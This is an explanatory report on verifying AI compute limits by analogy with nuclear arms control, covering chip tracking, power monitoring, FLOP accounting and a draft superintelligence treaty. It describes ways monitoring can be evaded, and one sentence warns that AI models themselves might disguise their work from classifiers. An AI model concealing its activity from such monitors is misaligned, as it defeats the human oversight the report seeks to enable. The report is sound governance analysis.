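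Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire and agreed with Russia to extend it for five years without a warhead freeze. Billingslea thought Putin's acceptance of an overall warhead limit was too valuable to waste. That acceptance was new, but a one-year freeze on Russia's terms would have been weaker than the 1991 pledges, which at least promised to withdraw particular weapons.

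### Counting warheads in storage

Inspectors could count stored warheads by checking each country's declaration of its storage sites and what each container held. They would choose containers at random and measure the radiation coming from each one instead of opening it.

The odds of catching a cheat work as they did in New START's missile inspections. If a country declared 500 containers free of nuclear weapons and 50 of them secretly held warheads, testing 20 would give inspectors about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. But sampling can't detect warheads in a bunker that the country never declared, and a bunker is easier to leave off a declaration than a silo. If Russia hid five percent of its stockpile, that would be 220 warheads, more than all the short-range nuclear weapons the United States has.

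A detailed radiation measurement can reveal how a warhead works. An information barrier is meant to prevent this. The detector sends its reading to a sealed computer, which compares it with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. New START's neutron test for decoys worked on a similar principle, although it only had to show that an object was not nuclear.

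Scientists have tried the main parts of such a system:

- In July 1989 American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on a missile tube of the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They detected the uranium and plutonium in the warhead inside, which proved that the method worked and also why a barrier was necessary.
- From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed ways to verify plutonium from weapons without revealing its shape or composition. They found the task technically feasible, but the two governments never put the system into use.
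- In August 2000 the Los Alamos laboratory showed Russian officials a working system that measured a real plutonium weapon component and displayed only whether it passed each test.
- In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed the dismantlement of a mock warhead, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the owner, and British participants played the inspectors.

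These trials support the view that the physics is manageable, but they involved single objects in prepared settings. In a real inspection, the owner would worry that the box leaked secrets, and the inspectors that the owner had rigged it. The test inspectors need also depends on the kind of cheating they expect. Under an agreement to destroy warheads, a country might present a lump of plutonium as a warhead and keep the real one, so the test must be demanding. Under a ceiling on warhead numbers, a country would try to pass a warhead off as something else, so inspectors mainly need to rule out nuclear material. Even that is not simple, because uranium emits few neutrons and shielding can hide some of the radiation.

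Vaddi and Acton suggested starting with empty bunkers. Inspectors would confirm that storage sites not in use for nuclear weapons held none, which would give both sides practice without exposing a warhead.

### Delivery systems that the definitions missed

New START covered intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and Russia has been developing weapons that fit none of these categories. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in an October 2025 test, but Kristensen and Korda think it is probably several years from deployment. Kinzhal is a ballistic missile with a claimed range of up to 2,000 kilometres, carried by MiG-31K fighters. SALT II would have counted such missiles, but New START did not.

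Article V of New START let either side raise the question of a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. The two sides would then have had to agree on whether the weapon counted, and its owner could deploy it in the meantime. Vaddi and Acton expected this process to end in deadlock. Their proposed successor treaty dealt with the new weapons one by one.

| Weapon | Proposed rule |
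|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered torpedo | Counts as a delivery vehicle carrying one warhead |
| Land-based intercontinental glider, nuclear or conventional | Counts like an ICBM |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Banned, including research |
| Air-launched ballistic missile or glider with a range above 600 km | Allowed only on heavy bombers that count or on short-range fighters |
| Nuclear glider launched from a ship or submarine | Counts if deployed |

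A glider here is a weapon that a rocket boosts to high speed and that then glides unpowered through the atmosphere. Russia accepted that one glider, Avangard, counted under New START because an existing ICBM launches it.

Torpedoes would be easy to count because dedicated submarines would carry them, much as missile submarines carry SLBMs. A submarine with six launchers and eight torpedoes would add six to the launcher count and eight each to the counts of delivery vehicles and warheads.

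The rule for aircraft would bar Russia from putting Kinzhal on its Backfire bomber, which New START did not count, and the United States from putting long-range gliders on converted bombers. Fighters with a range under 2,000 kilometres could carry such missiles freely. A fighter of that range can fly at most 1,000 kilometres out and return, so it would need a missile with a range of 4,500 kilometres to reach the 5,500-kilometre strategic threshold. Missiles with a longer range would count as a new kind.

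Vaddi and Acton proposed that any new, unforeseen kind of weapon with strategic range count automatically, with the two sides negotiating only over details such as inspections. They would also agree on lists of examples that did and did not qualify, and declare each year what they were developing. The American Senate would have been a problem, because the plan covered conventional as well as nuclear weapons. In 2010 the Senate had stated its understanding that future conventional systems of strategic range would not be "new kinds" unless they met the treaty's existing definitions.

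Counting the new weapons would barely change the totals. In 2019 the Russian news agency TASS reported plans for more than 30 Poseidons, and 30 warheads are about two percent of the New START limit. The stronger reason to count them is that a country could keep adding weapons in an exempt category.

Vaddi and Acton left short-range weapons out of their proposal, arguing that the real choice was between limits on strategic forces and no limits at all. Billingslea said that any agreement without a cap on all warheads would be an "abject failure". Limiting only strategic forces produced the five-year extension of New START, but neither approach has produced a new treaty.

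### Limiting delivery vehicles again

China's growing arsenal makes a limit on total warheads even harder. Its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one. Two days after the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Lewis (2026) argued in *The 700 Club* that the United States and Russia would not come down to China's level, and that verifying such a deal would require more inspection than China has ever accepted. Lewis proposed that all three countries pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers.

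The forces are much closer by that measure. Lewis estimates 492 for China, or 642 if it loaded every launcher, against 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia in 2022. No country would have to cut its forces, and the counting could be done by satellite. Each government would need to state which of its systems counted. That is awkward for China's empty silos and its H-6N bomber, whose range is far below New START's threshold.

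An agreement may be slightly more politically feasible than before. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping's statement before the summit did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

Like SALT I, the pledge would not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Lewis concedes that it would not stop China from moving toward parity, and wants it mainly to buy time for talks.

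## Choosing a unit for AI: chips, power, chip-hours or training computation

A treaty limiting AI could count the AI chips a country has, the electric power its data centers draw, the hours its chips run, or the FLOP (arithmetic steps) that go into each training run. Of the four, training FLOP is the most closely related to what the finished model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that models trained with more computation tend to predict unseen data better, and that better prediction usually brings new abilities, some of them dangerous. But the computation happens inside a building, where satellites cannot observe it.

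### From chips to training computation

One formula connects the units:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run.

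A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day at 40 percent utilisation. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 chips for the same 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

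The same training run takes fewer chips when they are newer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in wide use in 2026, reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 40,000 of them can do a run that took 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the power needed by multiplying the chip's rated power by the number of chips, by 1.82 to include other computing equipment, and by the ratio of the building's total power to the power of all its computing equipment. The table assumes a ratio of 1.2, mostly to account for cooling.

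| | Chip of 10^15 FLOP/s, 700 watts | Blackwell chip, 1,200 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10^24 FLOP in 29 days | 1,000 | 400 |
| Power drawn | 1.5 megawatts | 1.0 megawatts |
| Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 29 days | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Power drawn | 153 megawatts | 105 megawatts |
| Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 28 million |

The formula is exact, but two of its inputs, utilisation and peak speed, are hard for outsiders to know. Utilisation varies with the software and the network between chips. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for others, though they are unsure of these figures. Peak speed depends on the number format. Chips usually store each number in 16 bits but can also use 8, which is less precise. A Blackwell chip does about twice as many steps per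 second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The next table shows what 40,000 Blackwell chips could do in the same 29 days.

| Utilisation | 16-bit format | 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, although the chips and dates are the same. An inspector who knew only the chips and dates could not tell whether the run had passed 10^26 FLOP.

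The same problem affects estimates of past models. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100, but did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits and 30 percent utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The V100 is about eight times slower in 32-bit format, so assuming 32 bits would have given about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training computation, but they think the details matter little because the amount used in the largest runs was growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a rule that only requires developers to report large runs. A treaty ceiling needs more precision, because a government accused of breaking it would dispute every assumption, as the Soviet Union did when the United States called the SS-25 a new type of missile. Negotiators could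 agree on a convention for counting operations in different number formats. American export rules already weight a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so 10^15 operations in 16-bit format count the same as 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit format.

### Counting and locating chips

Chips are easiest to count when they are new, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think monitors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data center. START I similarly placed monitors outside the plants that assembled mobile missiles. But most of these chip and memory plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an agreement between the United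 States and China would depend on other governments.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, researchers could match 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that with more work researchers would trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A working cluster of a million chips as fast as the H100 could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days. It would be very hard to hide, but many smaller clusters would not be.

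Sales records may also fail to show who holds the chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and distributors, which pass chips on to many small resellers, so a sales record may name a company that no longer has them.

A treaty would also have to define an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten count only chips built for AI, not ordinary processors or consumer graphics cards, and they leave open whether the excluded chips could also train a prohibited model. Any cut-off based on speed would raise the same problem as heavy missiles did in 1972, because engineers can design to just under the limit.

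The United States already has some experience of finding chips abroad, because it restricts their export to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways the bureau could check that exported chips stay where they should.

The established method is to visit the data center, count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with the export records. This can fail if inspectors look only at labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working copies of the servers, with serial-number stickers attached, after the real ones had gone. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. In a stronger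 test, a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

Inspectors could also ask the owner to send chips, chosen at random by serial number, to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The owner could not easily retrieve a smuggled chip in that time. The burden would be small, since data centers already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The method needs no new technology, but it does need a central registry of who owns which chip, and no such registry exists.

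In a third approach, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 1,500 kilometres in five milliseconds, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that satellite positioning signals are too weak to reach inside data centers, which is one reason to measure delay instead.

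These "pings" are close to deployment. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot find one stored in a warehouse. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer pings from a different location. A long delay does not prove that a chip is far away, because a slow network can also cause one. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that pings backed by physical inspections are the best available approach, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the weaknesses of pings.

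The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and in mid-November it was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

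The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text describes audits as "periodic" and does not require surprise, so an owner would have time to move chips. The objection is sound, and New START limited this problem by having inspectors name the base they would visit only after they had landed.

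### Data-center power

The largest data centers are easy to find without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. They equate that with 10,000 H100s, although Epoch AI's formula would put that many chips closer to 15 megawatts at full load. A site of this size needs cooling towers or large water chillers, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling stands out. Joshua Clymer built a classifier for satellite images that recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

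Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A data center with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. On these figures, satellites would probably find the site of a month-long 10^26 FLOP run and miss the site of a 10^24 run. A longer 10^26 run would be harder to find because it needs fewer chips. A site with 10,000 chips as fast as the H100, about the smallest that satellites can find, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

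A limit on power would also allow more computation over time, because each generation of chips does more work for the same electricity. In the example above, a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a third less power on Blackwell chips, so a 150-megawatt ceiling chosen for H100s would allow nearly 1.5 times as much computation after an upgrade.

Electricity use also doesn't reveal whether the chips are training a new model, answering users' questions or simulating the climate. Cryptocurrency mines draw heavy, steady power too, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the country, some with capacities up to 500 megawatts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no study measuring how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

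Power is more useful for catching false declarations. Five thousand Blackwell chips should draw about 13 megawatts. If a country declared that many at a site drawing 100 megawatts, it would have to explain the difference, and inspectors would know where to go. There are also few enough large sites for inspectors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though it probably misses some in China.

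### Chip-hours

Chip-hours measure how much computing a country has done, while a ceiling on chips or power limits its capacity. Cloud companies already record chip-hours because they rent out computing power by the hour, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. However, each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer with its own data center has no billing records. To monitor that developer, a foreign inspector would need its internal logs and some reason to believe they are accurate.

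*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting". The owner of a data center declares what every chip did, inspectors verify as many of the declared chip-hours as they can, and the owner then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

Suppose a site has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives it 14.4 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors verify 95 percent of them, 720,000 chip-hours remain unverified. At 40 percent utilisation, those are enough for 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, so the inspectors could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^24. A cautious inspector would assume that a cheater might achieve higher utilisation, up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at full peak speed.

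Verifying the other 95 percent is the hard part. Software classifiers can estimate what chips are doing from their power use, memory traffic and communication with each other. In tests on ten kinds of AI model, classifiers identified training 95 percent of the time. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against someone disguising the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or AI models themselves, might do so.

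A physical restriction would be harder to evade. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. A slow link can carry text to and from users, but chips in a large training run must constantly exchange much larger updates. Scher and Thiergart think the restriction would take only minor changes to existing equipment, plus on-site inspectors to check that nobody adds a cable. It may become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

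### Training-run FLOP

Training FLOP is counted for each model, which makes it the most natural unit for a rule about which models a developer may build. A developer can also estimate it before training begins. But outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's count. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

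A developer can calculate the figure in two ways, and the European Commission (2025) provides for both in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act. The hardware-based approach is the formula above. The other approach counts the arithmetic in the model. For every word fragment, or token, that a language model reads in training, it performs about two steps per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to correct itself, so

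FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who also had an estimate based on hardware could compare the two, and a hardware estimate five times as large would suggest an undeclared run. The formula applies to models that use all their parameters on every token. The Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* notes that computation is harder to estimate for more complex designs.

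The parties would also have to agree on which stages of development to count. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, would count only pretraining, because the later stages then took around 1 percent as much computation, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew. Developers have since begun using far more computation for reinforcement learning. The AI Act counts all the stages before release.

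To check a declared figure, inspectors could recompute parts of the training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, with a list of the data used between them, and hand over a short code computed from each copy. Any later change to a copy would change its code. Inspectors would then repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals to see whether they got the same result. If 2 percent of the intervals were false, repeating 100 chosen at random would give an 87 percent chance of catching at least one.

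The obstacle is finding somewhere to do this. The developer would not want its model on a foreign government's computers, and the inspectors would not trust the developer's computers. Proposed solutions are still at the research stage. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that depends on new monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices to record network traffic and doing the checking on computers cut off from every network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without trusting either side's chips.

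The chip could also keep the count itself. An H100 has counters that track its arithmetic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari reports an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one.

### Inspectors in place of new technology

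The methods that check chip use most closely are therefore the least developed. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, but that more access could often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to job logs, code and staff messages, while auditors compare chip makers' sales records with the declared chips.

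This would work against a company trying to hide a training run among its ordinary jobs, since thousands of chips leave many traces in the logs. The article compares it with American and Russian inspectors counting warheads in each other's bases. But New START inspectors learned only the number of reentry vehicles, which the host could cover, while an inspector reading a company's code would learn how to build the model. The article argues that states can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true of a determined spy agency, but no government has yet agreed to hand them over.

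Surveys sort the verification methods in different ways. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten of them by how much access the inspected country must grant, beginning with satellites and other national technical means. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, distinguishes proofs, monitoring built into the infrastructure, and oversight by people. The table groups methods by the unit each would check. Its ratings draw on Ansari, Avellar and Grunewald, and Scher and Thiergart.

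| Method | Unit it checks | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Chips | In use, with gaps after resale |
| Site visits and serial numbers | Chips | In use for export controls |
| Location pings | Chips | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a product |
| Random return requests | Chips | Needs a registry but no new technology |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Power | Usable for large sites |
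| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours | Exist, but stay with each provider |
| Classifying what chips are doing | Chip-hours | Works with cooperative operators |
| Recomputing samples of declared work | Training FLOP | Research |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Training FLOP | Research |

### The four units against the four tests

| Unit | Can the other side see it? | Does it track the danger? | What could replace it? | Can negotiators define it? |
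|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | At the factory, and afterwards with inspections | Loosely | Faster chips | Yes, with a cut-off for speed |
| Power | Yes, above about 10 megawatts | Loosely | More efficient chips, many small sites | Easily |
| Chip-hours | Only with logs or hardware access | Better | Faster chips | Yes, with a rate for each type of chip |
| Training FLOP | Only with the developer's records | Best of the four | Better training methods | Yes, once the parties fix the format and the stages that count |

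No unit passes every test, and the parties would probably use more than one. An agreement could set its limit in training FLOP, register chips to establish how much computation each side could do, and use power to look for undeclared sites. New START backed up its count of warheads with a limit on launchers, and total speed in FLOP/s could serve as a similar backup for AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also considered memory speed and the connections between chips, but judged them too complex and variable for the main trigger.

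### How chips differ from silos

Missile silos were few, immovable and purely military. Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips, which trucks can move. Most do civilian work, so a ceiling on chips would restrict ordinary businesses as well as the most advanced developers. A ceiling on Russia's short-range launchers would raise the same problem on a much smaller scale, because they mostly carry conventional weapons.

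Chips also improve faster than missiles did. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit format, a twentieth of Blackwell's. A country that replaced every V100 with a Blackwell chip would have 20 times the computing speed with the same number of chips. Under SALT I, by comparison, putting MIRVs on American missiles raised the number of warheads about fourfold in a decade.

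START I handled missiles of different sizes by attributing a number of warheads to each type, and the same method suits chips. If the H100 counts as one, the Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half and the V100 as about an eighth, so a limit of 100,000 units would allow about 40,000 Blackwells or 800,000 V100s. Koopmanschap and Barten already measure data centers in H100-equivalents. Attribution would be easier than it was for missiles, because manufacturers publish the speeds of their chips to attract buyers, and any buyer can test them. Negotiators would still have to rate every new chip as it came out, whereas under START I they had to rate a new missile only when one side tested it.

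## Writing a compute limit: proposed thresholds and the case for and against them

Laws and draft agreements use compute thresholds (amounts of training computation, measured in FLOP) as either triggers or ceilings. A developer whose model passes a trigger must report the model, test it or publish a safety plan, but may still build it. A ceiling is a limit that no developer may exceed. The American and European thresholds in law in 2026 are all triggers, and ceilings exist only in proposals.

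### Triggers in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold. Developers had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s. Such a cluster could finish a 10^26 run in about a month, so the government would have known where the largest runs could take place. The Commerce Department was supposed to update the thresholds, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

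The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its test results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, which is quicker than amending the law.

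Whether a model exceeds the threshold depends on what counts as training. The AI Act's total includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. A model could therefore be below 10^25 in a public estimate but above it under the Act.

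A threshold also needs a rule for modified models, much as SALT II did for modified missiles. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation.

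California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Computation that counts | Who can change it |
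|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Operations used to train the model | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Everything meant to improve the model before release | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training and later modifications by the developer | State legislature, on the yearly advice of the state's technology department |

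### A draft ceiling

The most detailed proposal for a compute limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, a California non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction.

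Article I commits each country not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so under the same article anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build it. This works like the type rules for missiles, which count something visible without requiring proof of what is inside.

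Article IV sets the limits. The last column gives the time that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need to reach each threshold, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years |
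| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over 73 days |

The draft handles number formats by counting operations in two ways and using the higher result. One method counts every operation equally, and the other converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent. A total of 10^24 operations in 32-bit format counts as 2 × 10^24. The same number in 8-bit format counts as 10^24, although it is equivalent to only half as many 16-bit operations, so a developer can't lower the count by using a format less precise than 16-bit.

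A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must first hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP required. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The run can use only methods on an approved list. A technical body that the agreement would create can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run. It can also authorise exceptions, even above 10^24, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

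The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training covers the many large models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so nobody could recall them. The draft lets people keep using these models but not change them much. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit allows further training equal to 0.1% of the original computation. Even in 2024, further training usually took about ten times that share. The limit applies to each run separately, so inspectors would have to refuse a series of runs that each stayed just below it.

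Articles V and VI deal with chips:

- Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register the chips' locations and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.
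- Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
- Countries outside the agreement would normally be refused AI chips and the machines that make them.

Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Under Article VII, inspectors would continuously check what the declared chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that could not be checked. Article VIII would restrict research into making training more efficient.

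The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is faster than anything in the nuclear treaties. But either country could use its veto to keep an outdated threshold in place.

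In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an earlier, much simpler proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. It would have banned training above a threshold for the parties to agree on, and it called for emergency plans, whistleblower protections and negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. Omitting the number makes a draft easier to support but leaves the hardest part to negotiators, as SALT I did when it limited "heavy" missiles without defining them. Scher and colleagues include numbers, which they describe as best guesses, to make their proposal more concrete.

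### Why the ceiling is below existing models

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

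The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains its choice in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. FLOP can be estimated in advance. But nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to build superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research on its own. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

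The institute also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after two years a 10^24 FLOP run would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the institute wrote. That is more than either of the models above used. The limit would therefore be roughly a freeze by the time it began, though it looks like a step backward. The institute adds that newer data suggest an even faster trend.

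A higher threshold would be easier to check. The institute concedes that a run with 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one with 1,000, and that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, but it gave ease of checking little weight. It also acknowledges that the thresholds are a gamble, since 10^24 FLOP might already be enough to train a superintelligence with existing methods.

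One of the draft's assumptions may be out of date. The draft says countries must stop before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research, because after that they would also have to control how people use existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a ceiling on training alone would no longer achieve the draft's aim, because people could keep using existing models in the declared data centers to find better training methods unless inspectors also controlled that use.

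### The case for a ceiling

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping, because governments impose strict limits on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. They also think no country can solve the problem by stopping alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that the ceiling has to apply everywhere, and that only the two leading countries have enough influence to make that happen.

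They acknowledge that the agreement might last for decades and would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that it would give governments new powers to watch chips and researchers, but they think a company or a handful of people controlling a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computation alone would fail as methods improved.

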